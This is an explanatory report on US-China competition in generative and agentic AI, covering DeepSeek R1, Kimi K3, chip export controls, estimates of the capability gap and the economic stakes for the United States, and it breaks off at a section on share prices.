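# What the United States would lose if China led in generative and agentic AI, and the "wake-up call" over Chinese models

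## Background: Chinese AI models and American alarm

American companies make the most capable AI models that the public can use, and the best Chinese models trail them by some months. Many American officials, executives and analysts think the country's wealth and military power depend on keeping that lead, and some think the country would not regain it after losing it to China. Their warnings have been loudest just after a Chinese company released a model that came close to the American ones. The two biggest alarms followed DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 and Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026.

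What the United States would lose if China led in AI is a separate question from whether the alarm over Chinese models is accurate, though people tend to combine the two. The United States could lose a great deal from a Chinese lead that is still a long way off, or less than the warnings suggest from one that is close.

### Who is involved

DeepSeek is a Hangzhou company affiliated with the hedge fund High-Flyer. Moonshot AI is a Beijing start-up founded in 2023 by the computer scientist Yang Zhilin. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud conglomerate, publishes the Qwen family of models. Their main American rivals are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google, which makes Gemini. Nvidia, also an American company, designs the chips that much of the industry, including DeepSeek, depends on. The White House decides, through the Commerce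 Department, which of those chips Nvidia may sell to China. Congress can write limits on these sales into law, and some members have pressed the White House to tighten them.

### The technology and the chips

A generative model produces text, code, images or other content in response to a request. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes a training example in which the request is for a short poem ending in "was tentacles all along". The response is two stanzas about people who dive for pearls and gold and find something else. The model itself is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the outputs are good.

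An agent is a generative model set up to carry out a multi-step task by itself, using software tools. OpenAI released one, Operator, three days after R1 came out. It could browse the web and interact with pages, though a reviewer quoted by CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, found it usually more trouble than it was worth. Agents have since taken on larger tasks. *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot's launch post for K3, describes a 48-hour run in which the model, working alone with open-source design software, designed a small chip and checked the design. This was a company's showcase, and the chip existed only in simulation, but it still marks a difference between the two alarms. The first was about R1, a generative model that could not use even a search engine or a calculator, and the second was largely about an agentic model.

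Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run them on their own machines and alter them. The developer may still keep the training data and code private, as Taboga (2026) notes in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*. R1 is an open-weight model, and by September 2025 people had downloaded it 10.9 million times from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models private and sell access. Even when anyone can download a model, running it may require hardware that few people own. Moonshot recommends linking at least 64 specialized chips to run K3, so most people who use it will go through a company that owns such a system.

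Compute means the chips and computing capacity used to train and run a model. DeepSeek trained V3, the model underneath R1, on 2,048 Nvidia chips in about two months. More compute generally produces a better model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, illustrates this with made-up numbers in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay from the week after R1's release: a $1 million training run might yield a model that solves 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million run 40 percent, and a $100 million run 60 percent. Serving customers also takes compute, and a company can run out. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers two days after launching K3 because demand had outgrown its capacity, according to *What is China's Kimi K3 and why is the US so rattled* (2026), a CNN explainer carried by Egypt Independent.

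Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. DeepSeek did this openly with its own work, using about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by an intermediate version of R1, to train six much smaller models. Four were built on Alibaba's Qwen and two on Llama, from the American company Meta. Distillation becomes contentious when a company uses a competitor's model without permission. Both DeepSeek and Moonshot have been accused of this, and both deny it.

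Export controls here are American limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The Biden administration introduced the rules on high-end AI chips in October 2022, and they kept Nvidia's H100 out of China from the day it went on sale. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version for the Chinese market with the same computing power but slower connections between chips, according to *DeepSeek Debates* by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. The H800 complied with the rules for about a year, until the Commerce Department banned it in October 2023. When R1 came out, Nvidia could still sell China the H20, which is worse for training models but better for running them. The Biden administration issued a flurry of further rules before it left office that month, and President Trump, on his first day back, ordered a review to close loopholes.

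R1 started an argument about whether US export controls on chips worked. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that the controls may be speeding China up by pushing its engineers to do more with less. Amodei drew nearly the opposite conclusion. He argued that many of DeepSeek's chips were ones the rules had not yet banned or had banned too late, that some were probably smuggled, and that the controls were meant to keep China from getting millions of chips, whereas DeepSeek had tens of thousands. CSET noted that DeepSeek may well have bought its H800s legally before October 2023, which would make its success a poor test of the stricter rules that came afterwards.

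### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek made it by training V3 with reinforcement learning. It gave the model problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program can check, and adjusted the model by rewarding correct answers. Guo and colleagues report that in an early version trained only this way, the success rate on the AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

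The finished R1 scored 79.8 percent on the same competition, against 79.2 for o1, OpenAI's reasoning model of the time. The two were about level in programming contests. R1 was somewhat weaker on graduate-level science questions (71.5 percent to 75.7) and a good deal weaker on short factual ones (30.1 to 47.0). DeepSeek tested R1 itself but took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports, because it had trouble accessing o1 from China. Within days, outside evidence broadly supported these results. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two anonymous answers, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model after the site adjusted for length and formatting.

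It was also cheap to use. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one), while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview, by Taboga's figures. Unlike o1, it showed users its reasoning, which Amodei suspects is a large part of why so many people noticed it. A week after the release, Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent in a day, and Trump said the release "should be a wake-up call."

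The most widely repeated figure was the cost of training, usually given as $6 million. This was the cost for V3, taken from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which DeepSeek published the month before R1. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. The report says this excludes earlier research and experiments. R1's additional training cost $294,000 by the same method, which DeepSeek disclosed only in September 2025. Taboga cites Stanford estimates of about $79 million for training GPT-4 and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

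Critics mostly accepted the arithmetic but disputed what people were comparing it with. A lab pays for chips, staff, failed attempts and years of research before it can do a final training run. SemiAnalysis put DeepSeek's spending on servers at about $1.6 billion, with a further $944 million to operate them. CSET thought the company had probably spent closer to $1 billion on chips and earlier research. These outsiders' guesses about a private company disagree, but either one is more than a hundred times the famous figure.

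Amodei disputed the popular claim that American companies spent billions to train comparable models, writing that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. He also guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was already falling about fourfold a year, which would put V3 roughly on an existing trend. Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for tighter controls, so his estimates deserve some caution. He still conceded that DeepSeek had come close to American models seven to ten months older for "a good deal less cost."

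There was also a suspicion that DeepSeek owed its savings to other companies' models. Researchers at OpenAI reportedly believed that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the reviewers of its *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that V3's training text, gathered from the web, contained some AI-written material. One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, told *Scientific American* that he could not be completely sure R1 had not been trained on OpenAI's outputs, but that other labs' attempts to repeat the method suggested it worked well enough without them.

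The $6 million figure is probably about right as the cost of one training run. Many of the people it alarmed took it as the cost of catching up with OpenAI, which was far higher.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as R1, and Moonshot presented it as the first open model of that size. The model contains 896 specialized components, called experts, but activates only 16 at a time, which holds down the cost of running it. At first, people could use K3 only through Moonshot's own services. Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* that the weights followed on 27 July. Markets had moved and American officials had responded before anyone outside the company could download the model.

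*Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported that Arena AI ranked K3 first in front-end coding, above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Front-end coding is the writing of the parts of a website or app that users see. Overall, K3 was behind both models. Moonshot acknowledged this in the Kimi launch post, writing that K3 "still trails the most powerful proprietary models" and naming those two. It also listed a noticeable gap in user experience among K3's limitations. The testing firm Artificial Analysis similarly ranked K3 third on its general index.

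Moonshot's detailed results are mixed, as one would expect from that. On SWE Marathon, a coding benchmark, K3 scored 42, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 39 and Fable 5 at 35. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, K3 scored 43.5, behind Fable 5 at 53.3. Moonshot ran many of these tests itself, often using different agent software for different models, so a gap of two or three points probably means little.

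K3 was not cheap in the way R1 had been. Moonshot charged $15 per million tokens of output, half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol and just under a third of Fable 5's. But K3 used roughly twice as many tokens as a typical model to do the same work, so its posted price understates what it costs to use. Taboga therefore compares the cost of running each model through the whole Artificial Analysis test suite, which was $2,437 for K3, $3,443 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $5,631 for Fable 5. K3 was still cheaper than both, but it was the slowest of the six models compared, and two of the others cost less than a third as much. Moonshot also did not claim that K3 was unusually cheap to train. Taboga sees K3 as significant because it showed that one more company could supply a model near the frontier, whereas R1 was significant for what it showed about the cost of making one.

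Some coverage applied the R1 story to K3 anyway. The CNN explainer in Egypt Independent describes K3 as a challenge to the belief that leading AI needs heavy spending on data centers and chips. That claim has much less support for K3 than it had for R1, because there is no training cost to cite and Moonshot ran short of computing capacity within two days. American officials and Anthropic accused Moonshot of distilling American models, which Moonshot denies. If the accusation is true, K3 is weaker evidence that Moonshot could get ahead, since it would have needed the American models to learn from.

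Two days after the launch, Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI." Shen quotes his estimate that the gap had shrunk to "something approaching a matter of weeks." Moonshot had ranked its own model behind two American ones, even though it had a commercial interest in agreeing with Fedasiuk.

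## What it means to lead in AI, and who leads now

Fedasiuk and Moonshot disagreed about how close K3 was to the best American models. Capability is one measure of leadership in AI, but people also call a country the leader when its businesses use AI more, other countries rely on its AI products, it has more chips, or it puts AI into more robots and factories. The United States can be ahead on one of these measures and behind on another.

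### What "lead" can mean

Anthropic's May 2026 policy paper *2028* divides the competition between the United States and China into four fronts. Intelligence is about which countries develop the most capable models. Domestic adoption is about which countries integrate AI best into their companies and public bodies. Global distribution is about whose AI the world economy runs on, including the chips and data centers underneath the models. Resilience is about which countries stay politically stable while AI changes their economies.

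Anthropic considers intelligence the most important of the four fronts, partly because better models also win customers at home and abroad. It concedes that China could make up for weaker models by building them into its economy and security services faster and by selling subsidized AI cheaply around the world. It treats compute as an input to all of them. It calls resilience important but sets it aside.

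Like Amodei's essay on R1, the paper comes from Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese companies and lobbies for tighter export controls. On the day K3 came out, Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that the company was urging tighter controls because Chinese rivals were closing the gap through unauthorized distillation. The paper's four definitions are useful even to someone who distrusts Anthropic's estimates, but its ranking of them is less neutral. If intelligence matters most and depends on compute, chip controls look like the most important policy. Someone who put adoption first would worry more about whether American manufacturers and hospitals use the models they can already buy.

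Kyle Chan puts more weight on the other kinds of lead. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, he describes Chinese developers as racing along other axes of progress because of constraints on the industry and Beijing's policy focus. These reasons reinforce each other, since a company that cannot get enough advanced chips has cause to compete on something other than model size, and Beijing is encouraging it to. Anthropic cites the same policies, namely the AI+ Initiative, which promotes the use of AI across the economy, and an emphasis on "embodied intelligence", meaning AI in robots and other machines. On Chan's account, a cheap and slightly inferior Chinese model may still meet its developer's goals.

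Another measure of leadership is the number of strong developers. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) compares three leading American frontier developers with a changing group of dozens in China. A country with many capable companies depends less on any one of them, and the Chinese company in the headlines has kept changing, from DeepSeek to Z.ai to Moonshot. Three may be too low a count for the United States, though. By September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI all had models ranked above K3, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

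### Measuring the capability gap

The measured gap between two models depends a great deal on the test. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates models for the US government, tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026. On a set of competition mathematics problems, CAISI (2026) measured 97 percent for V4 Pro and 100 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On rewriting command-line programs in a different programming language, the scores were 44 and 78. On hacking challenges, they were 32 and 71. The gap was therefore 3 points in mathematics and 39 in hacking. The mathematics problems have become too easy to separate the best models, since no model can score above 100.

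Developers also choose which results to publish. DeepSeek's selection made V4 Pro look about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but in CAISI's tests it was level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its tests before seeing the results, and two of the tests were not public, so a developer could not easily have trained on their questions.

Much the same happened with GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June. Z.ai placed it between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), it scored 42 percent on the program-rewriting test, compared with 61 percent for Opus 4.8. Yet GLM-5.2 had also topped a global ranking for agentic coding, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com staff article.

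CAISI has an interest in the outcome too. NIST, the standards agency it belongs to, says President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models and assess the state of international competition. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, which also administers the export controls. Outsiders can't rerun the private tests, but CAISI published its method and most of its scores, and it reproduced some of the developers' own results to check that it was running the models properly. For the mathematics tests, it used a prompt supplied by Z.ai. Scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it.

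User-preference leaderboards such as Arena's turn people's choices into ratings instead of using fixed questions. The Decoder reported that K3 had a rating of 1,679 on the front-end coding leaderboard, compared with 1,631 for Claude Fable 5. If the ratings follow the usual Elo scale, the 48-point gap means people would prefer K3's work about 57% of the time. These ratings are a good measure of what people like at first sight, but not of whether the code will still work after a month of changes.

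Several widely quoted figures for the gap are percentages. Bloomberg Intelligence, as ChinaTechNews.com reported, put it at an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, 9 percent in May 2026 and 6 percent in June. In April, Caixin Global (2026) reported a gap of 2.7 percent from Stanford's annual AI Index. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 percent and called it the lowest on record. These numbers can't all belong to one scale, because the "record low" in October is higher than Stanford's figure from six months before. A small percentage can also be a meaningful difference. K3 leads Fable 5 on the front-end board by only 3 percent of Fable 5's rating, but The Decoder called that a wide margin.

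### Turning scores into months

Estimates in months are easier to interpret, but they take more work. CAISI borrows a technique from educational testing, item response theory, which estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

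If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its probability of solving the task is one half. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, giving equal weight to each of five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then rescales the abilities so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a given task.

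V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each plus or minus 28. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of succeeding at a task are about 14 times V4 Pro's, so if V4 Pro has an even chance, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time. CAISI bases the eight-month lag on when American models were last at V4 Pro's level.

The research group Epoch AI makes a similar comparison using its own index. By its reckoning, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months up to the end of 2025, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months.

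Even when analysts agree on the scores, they can measure the gap in months in more than one way, because companies release models in jumps and a Chinese model rarely matches an American one exactly. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, describes three methods. Counting from the American frontier model just above the Chinese one makes the gap look short, while counting from the one just below makes it look long. The third method, which scaling01 prefers, is to fit smooth lines through both countries' models and measure the distance between them.

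For example, estimates of how far R1 trailed OpenAI's models vary with the method of counting, even when they use the same score for R1. Epoch AI scores R1, released in January 2025, at 139.3. It scores OpenAI's o1-mini, from September 2024, at 136.6 and o1, from December 2024, at 142.7. R1 was about four months behind counting from o1-mini, or about one month behind counting from o1. Drawing a straight line between the two OpenAI models gives a lag of about three months.

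The same lag in months also now means a larger gap in ability, because American frontier models are improving faster. They gained about 6 points a year on Epoch AI's index before reasoning models arrived in September 2024, and Epoch AI puts the rate since then at 14. A seven-month lag used to mean a gap of about 3.5 points, whereas a four-month lag now means nearly 5. So China could be fewer months behind but further behind in ability. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz made this point about K3 in *On Kimi K3*, writing that "the months are denser now" even though the gap was fewer months than before.

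Some estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, which only roughly matches a comparison of China with the United States. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed by four months, or 8 points, since January. At 14 points a year, 8 points would take nearly seven months, so the choice of method matters here too. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but Anthropic notes that Chinese companies seem to be keeping their best models private more often. If so, the open-weight lag will increasingly overstate China's lag.

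### "Weeks", or most of a year

*As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reports that in late 2022 some experts put the US lead over China at three years or more. By April 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put it at three to six months. In a paper in May, Anthropic estimated "at least several months" and acknowledged that such estimates are uncertain.

Press estimates of the US lead shrank after K3 launched. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared the next day. Chow wrote that the lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks" after new models from Moonshot and Alibaba. His article discloses that Alibaba owns the newspaper that published it. According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*, Fedasiuk's report presented K3 as overturning the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month lag.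 He was less certain when he spoke to Chow: "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on."

The estimate of "weeks" could come from Artificial Analysis's ranking, which placed K3 above Claude Opus 4.8. That model had been Anthropic's flagship until Fable 5 replaced it in June, only weeks earlier. But this estimate measures the lag from the American model just above K3, the method that gives R1 a lag of one month, and it relies on one general index.

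K3 looked weaker on harder and longer tasks. The Decoder reported that it solved about 39 percent of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level math problems, while some American models solved close to 90 percent. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), conducted with the British government's AI Security Institute, tested its hacking ability. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the most capable models did so in six or seven. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the best models did so for 20 flaws on average.

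These were preliminary results in one field, and the testers did not convert them into a lag in months, although they had done so for earlier Chinese models. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes the British institute's finding that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months before them, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute measured somewhat longer gaps on long tasks.

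| Date | Who estimated it | What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| To December 2025 | Epoch AI | Best models on a combined index | 7 months on average |
| April 2026 | Stanford AI Index, in Caixin Global | Top models | 2.7 percent |
| April 2026 | Scott Bessent | An official's estimate | 3 to 6 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks | About 8 months |
| June 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence | Performance of Chinese and American models | 6 percent |
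| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall and in hacking | About 6 months and 4 months |
| July 2026 | Ryan Fedasiuk | K3 | "A matter of weeks" |
| July 2026 | thezvi | K3, a personal judgment | At least 4 months, probably 6 |
| October 2026 | China Daily | Top models | About 3 percent |
| November 2026 | Ahmed, in Tom's Hardware | A forecast for Chinese models | Up to 9 months |

Most estimates based on a broad set of tests put Chinese models four to eight months behind American ones. In July, the claim that K3 was only weeks behind was defensible on some measures, but it did not hold once American companies released new models. By mid-September, K3 had dropped from third to ninth on the Artificial Analysis ranking, ABC News reported.

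News from November suggests that the lag is more likely to grow than shrink in the near future. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives a lag of up to nine months and blames export controls and a crackdown on distillation, among other things. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had got better at blocking distillation. Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that month, and says a new design lets it match models three or four times its size.

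These comparisons are incomplete because they mostly cover models that the public can use. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. One of them, Mozilla, used it to fix more security bugs in its Firefox browser in a month than in all of 2025. CAISI also tested the model. On building working attacks from known software flaws, Mythos Preview scored 57, compared with 41 for the best publicly released model in the comparison and 21 for GLM-5.2. Leaving out Mythos Preview would cut the American lead over GLM-5.2 from 36 points to about 20. Chinese companies also have unreleased models, and outsiders can't compare them with the American ones. But while American companies hold back models like Mythos Preview, the public record probably understates their lead.

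A time lag also doesn't measure how fast China would progress alone. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what China gets from its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States, including smuggled chips and distillation. They want to know what the gap would be if American companies slowed down.

### Compute

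The American lead in compute is much larger than the lead in models. Anthropic cites an analysis that projects Huawei, China's best-known designer of AI chips, will produce 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The analysis is based on the two companies' product roadmaps, so it assumes both will make roughly what they plan to. It measures "total processing performance", a figure from the American export rules that combines a chip's operations per second with the number of bits each operation handles. This figure leaves out memory, the connections between chips and software quality, which all affect how useful a chip is for AI.

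The 4 percent figure compares two companies, not two countries. Nvidia sells to customers around the world. Google and Amazon make their own AI chips, which would increase the American total, and Huawei is not the only Chinese chipmaker. Chinese developers also use a lot of Nvidia hardware, including chips they rent abroad. The Business Times cites a New York Times report that one company was running Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Malaysian data center.

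Anthropic also cites a country-level estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightens its restrictions. The present ratio is presumably lower. Washington has since moved in that direction with a rule that, from 19 November 2026, requires licenses for large-scale Chinese use of advanced American chips in overseas data centers. If Moonshot loses all its overseas compute, it expects to need a year or more between major releases, up from six months.

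The United States leads by only a few months despite having perhaps ten times the compute, partly because returns to compute diminish. In Amodei's made-up example, a tenfold advantage in compute raises a model's score on a coding test by only 20 percentage points. Distillation and good Chinese engineering may explain some of the rest.

### Two test cases

In July 2026, the Chinese model K3 topped a coding leaderboard but trailed overall. China did lead in something, and a web designer choosing a model then had good reason to try K3 first. But K3 was far behind at mathematics and hacking, so China did not lead in model capability in the sense that the big warnings require. A reasonable standard is that China would lead in capability if its best models beat the best American ones across a wide range of tasks, on tests that the developers did not choose. Average performance should not be the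 only measure, though, because a country that was behind on average but ahead in hacking could do a lot of damage with that one skill.

The other case is a country with weaker models that it uses in more factories. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese models are eight months behind, and that Chinese factories adopt a model one year after its release while American factories take two. An American factory is then using AI from the frontier of 24 months ago. A Chinese factory is using a year-old model that was eight months behind when it was released, so it matches the American frontier of 20 months ago. The Chinese factory has the better AI, even though the United States leads in models. Without faster adoption, the United States would need a one-year lead in models to draw level.

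How much it matters to have the best model depends on the use. For productivity, the model a factory has installed matters more than the best one in a laboratory. For hacking, a small team with early access to the best model may be enough. Anthropic argues that a government could deploy some new military capabilities within weeks.

There is little evidence on whether China is in the position of the second country. Caixin Global's summary of the Stanford index puts the United States ahead in models, with 50 to China's 30, and in private investment, while China leads in research publications and robots. But most factory robots repeat programmed movements and don't run on generative AI. The same summary gives robots a success rate of about 12 percent on real-world tasks. A lead in robots could become valuable once models can control them well, but it is not yet a lead in generative or agentic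 AI. As for sales abroad, Anthropic says that businesses still use Chinese open-weight models less than closed American ones. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that claim, though it may well be true.

| Kind of lead | Who leads in December 2026 | How sure we can be |
|---|---|---|
| Model capability overall | United States, probably by four to eight months | Very sure who leads, much less sure by how much |
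| Single skills | Usually the United States; K3 led in front-end coding in July | Fairly sure, but rankings can change within weeks |
| Compute | United States, by a wide margin | Very sure who leads; the ratio depends on how many American chips China can buy, smuggle or rent |
| Number of strong developers | Probably China | Moderately sure; it depends on how good a developer must be to count |
| Domestic adoption | Unclear | Unsure, for lack of comparable figures |
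| Worldwide distribution | Probably the United States among businesses; China is strong in open-weight models | Moderately sure |
| Robots and factories | China in robots; unclear for generative AI in factories | Fairly sure about robots, unsure about the rest |
| Political resilience | Unknown | Very unsure; there is no agreed measure |

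## What the American economy would lose

A Chinese lead in AI could cost Americans money. American developers could lose customers at home and abroad. Share prices could fall, and companies could stop building data centers. Productivity could grow more slowly, and researchers and new industries could settle in China. These losses differ a lot in size, and other Americans would gain from some of them.

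### Profits and exports

American developers make money by charging more for their models than it costs to run them. They can do this while their models are better than the alternatives, or while nobody sells a similar one for less. A Chinese developer with the best model could take the customers who pay most for quality. Chinese open-weight models already attract customers who care more about price. DoorDash, the American delivery company, uses Anthropic's models for its hardest tasks and those of the Chinese developer Moonshot for lighter ones, according to InternetUA's *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026). The article summarizes a Wall Street Journal report.

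The price gap is smaller than much of the coverage of K3 suggested. *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026) relayed the company's claim to rival the top American models "at a fraction of the cost", while a German market commentary, *Chinas neue KI sorgt für Panik?* (2026), called K3 hardly cheaper than those models. The measured savings fall between these two accounts. Running K3 through the Artificial Analysis tests cost 29 percent less than running GPT-5.6 Sol and 57 percent less than running Claude Fable 5. A company with a large AI bill would notice these savings, but they are much smaller than those R1 offered when it came out, when OpenAI's list price for o1-preview was about 27 times DeepSeek's.

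Exports are probably more exposed than sales at home, since foreign customers have less reason to prefer an American supplier. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di urges China to win over third countries with open-source technology and low prices. There are signs that low prices work. Gul reports that Xiaomi released its first MiMo model in 2025 and within 12 months accounted for nearly a fifth of the tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. But users of a marketplace shop around, and a fifth of the tokens is much less than a fifth of the spending if those tokens are cheap.

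The main objection to counting lost profits as a national loss is that customers keep the money. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows*, summarized the view on Wall Street as K3 being bad for OpenAI and Anthropic but good for everyone else. The net loss to the United States depends heavily on whether "everyone else" is mostly American.

### A worked example

Suppose an American firm pays an American developer $10 million a year for a model service. (The numbers are invented.) The developer spends $4 million on chips, electricity and labor to run the service, which leaves $6 million for research or its owners. The firm then switches to a Chinese open-weight model that does the job equally well. An American cloud company charges the firm $1 million a year to run the model and spends $0.8 million doing so. The Chinese developer receives nothing because it gave the weights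 away.

The firm saves $9 million, the American developer loses its $6 million margin, and the cloud company makes $0.2 million. The United States is better off by 9 − 6 + 0.2 = $3.2 million a year, which equals the fall in running costs from $4 million to $0.8 million. The other $5.8 million of the firm's saving is profit that has moved from one group of Americans to another. The $3.2 million is a gain only if the freed chips and workers are put to other uses.

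If the customer is foreign, it still saves $9 million, but none of that goes to Americans, and the United States loses $5.8 million.

| Customer | Who runs the Chinese model | Customer saves | American developer | American cloud | United States overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | American cloud | $9m | −$6m | +$0.2m | +$3.2m |
| American | Company in China | $9m | −$6m | 0 | +$3.0m |
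| Foreign | American cloud | $9m | −$6m | +$0.2m | −$5.8m |
| Foreign | Company in China | $9m | −$6m | 0 | −$6.0m |

These totals depend far more on the customer's nationality than on where the model runs. When an American firm buys the service from China, imports rise by $1 million, but the United States loses only the $0.2 million hosting profit. Security is a better reason than lost profit to care about where the model runs.

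If American clouds host the model for everyone and a share *d* of the customers who switch are American, the average effect on the United States per contract, in millions of dollars, is

3.2*d* − 5.8(1 − *d*) = 9*d* − 5.8

This is positive when *d* is above about 64 percent. So in this example the country gains from cheap Chinese models if at least roughly two-thirds of the lost business was domestic, and loses if most of it was exports.

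The result also depends on the new model being cheap to run as well as to buy. At K3's actual discount to GPT-5.6 Sol, the firm would pay $7.1 million. If K3 also cost $4 million to run, the firm would gain $2.9 million, the cloud company would gain $3.1 million and the developer would lose $6 million, so the United States would neither gain nor lose overall. If the customer were foreign, the $2.9 million gain would go abroad, and the United States would lose that amount.

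### Would American research run short of money?

The example leaves out what the developer would have done with its $6 million. If the money would have paid for the next model, customers who save today may get worse models later.

The danger is greatest when the follower is close behind. Suppose a model costs *F* to develop and earns a margin of *m* a month until, after *L* months, an equally good open-weight model pushes the price down to the running cost. The developer's profit is *mL* − *F*. With invented figures of $2 billion for *F* and $400 million for *m*, an eight-month lead yields a profit of $1.2 billion. A four-month lead yields a loss of $400 million, so a sensible investor would not fund the model.

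Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative attributed the January 2025 sell-off to investors' belief that "you can be a fast follower and capture a lot of the gains" (Meyer, 2025, *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*). If that is true, he said, it isn't worth spending ten times as much to be at the frontier. He added that nobody really knew whether it was true.

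The formula exaggerates the danger, because customers don't all leave as soon as a rival appears. Some have built their software around one supplier, and some won't use a Chinese model at any price. DoorDash kept Anthropic for the hard tasks, where a better model can command a higher price. Google can also pay for research out of its advertising business.

Investors have so far kept paying too. After the DeepSeek shock, OpenAI, Anthropic and others announced investments of many billions of dollars, InternetUA reports. *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) reports that Anthropic held the biggest initial public offering ever four months after K3. Anthropic's shares fell 8.5 percent the next day but stayed above the offer price. *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a December report in the Wall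 Street Journal that OpenAI was behind its internal revenue targets for the quarter. Cheap Chinese competition may be part of the reason, but outsiders can't distinguish its effect from that of weak demand or an overoptimistic target.

It is also unclear how much of the current spending is necessary for research. The AI critic Gary Marcus responded to K3 by contrasting a trillion dollars of American capital spending on AI with what China spends, Constantin reports. In 2025, President Trump called DeepSeek's methods "good because you don't have to spend as much money." If American developers can copy the cheaper methods, they can do the same research with less revenue. And if Chinese developers rely on distilling American models, cutting funding for American research would slow them down as well.

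Lower revenue would therefore probably slow American research without cutting off its funding. Companies that depend on model sales would be affected first. Investors would worry more about a lead that shrank to a few weeks and stayed there than about a 30 or 50 percent price gap, because companies would have hardly any time to earn back the cost of a new model.

### Share prices and investment

The two alarms are also remembered as stock-market crashes, though the second is harder to pin on a Chinese model.

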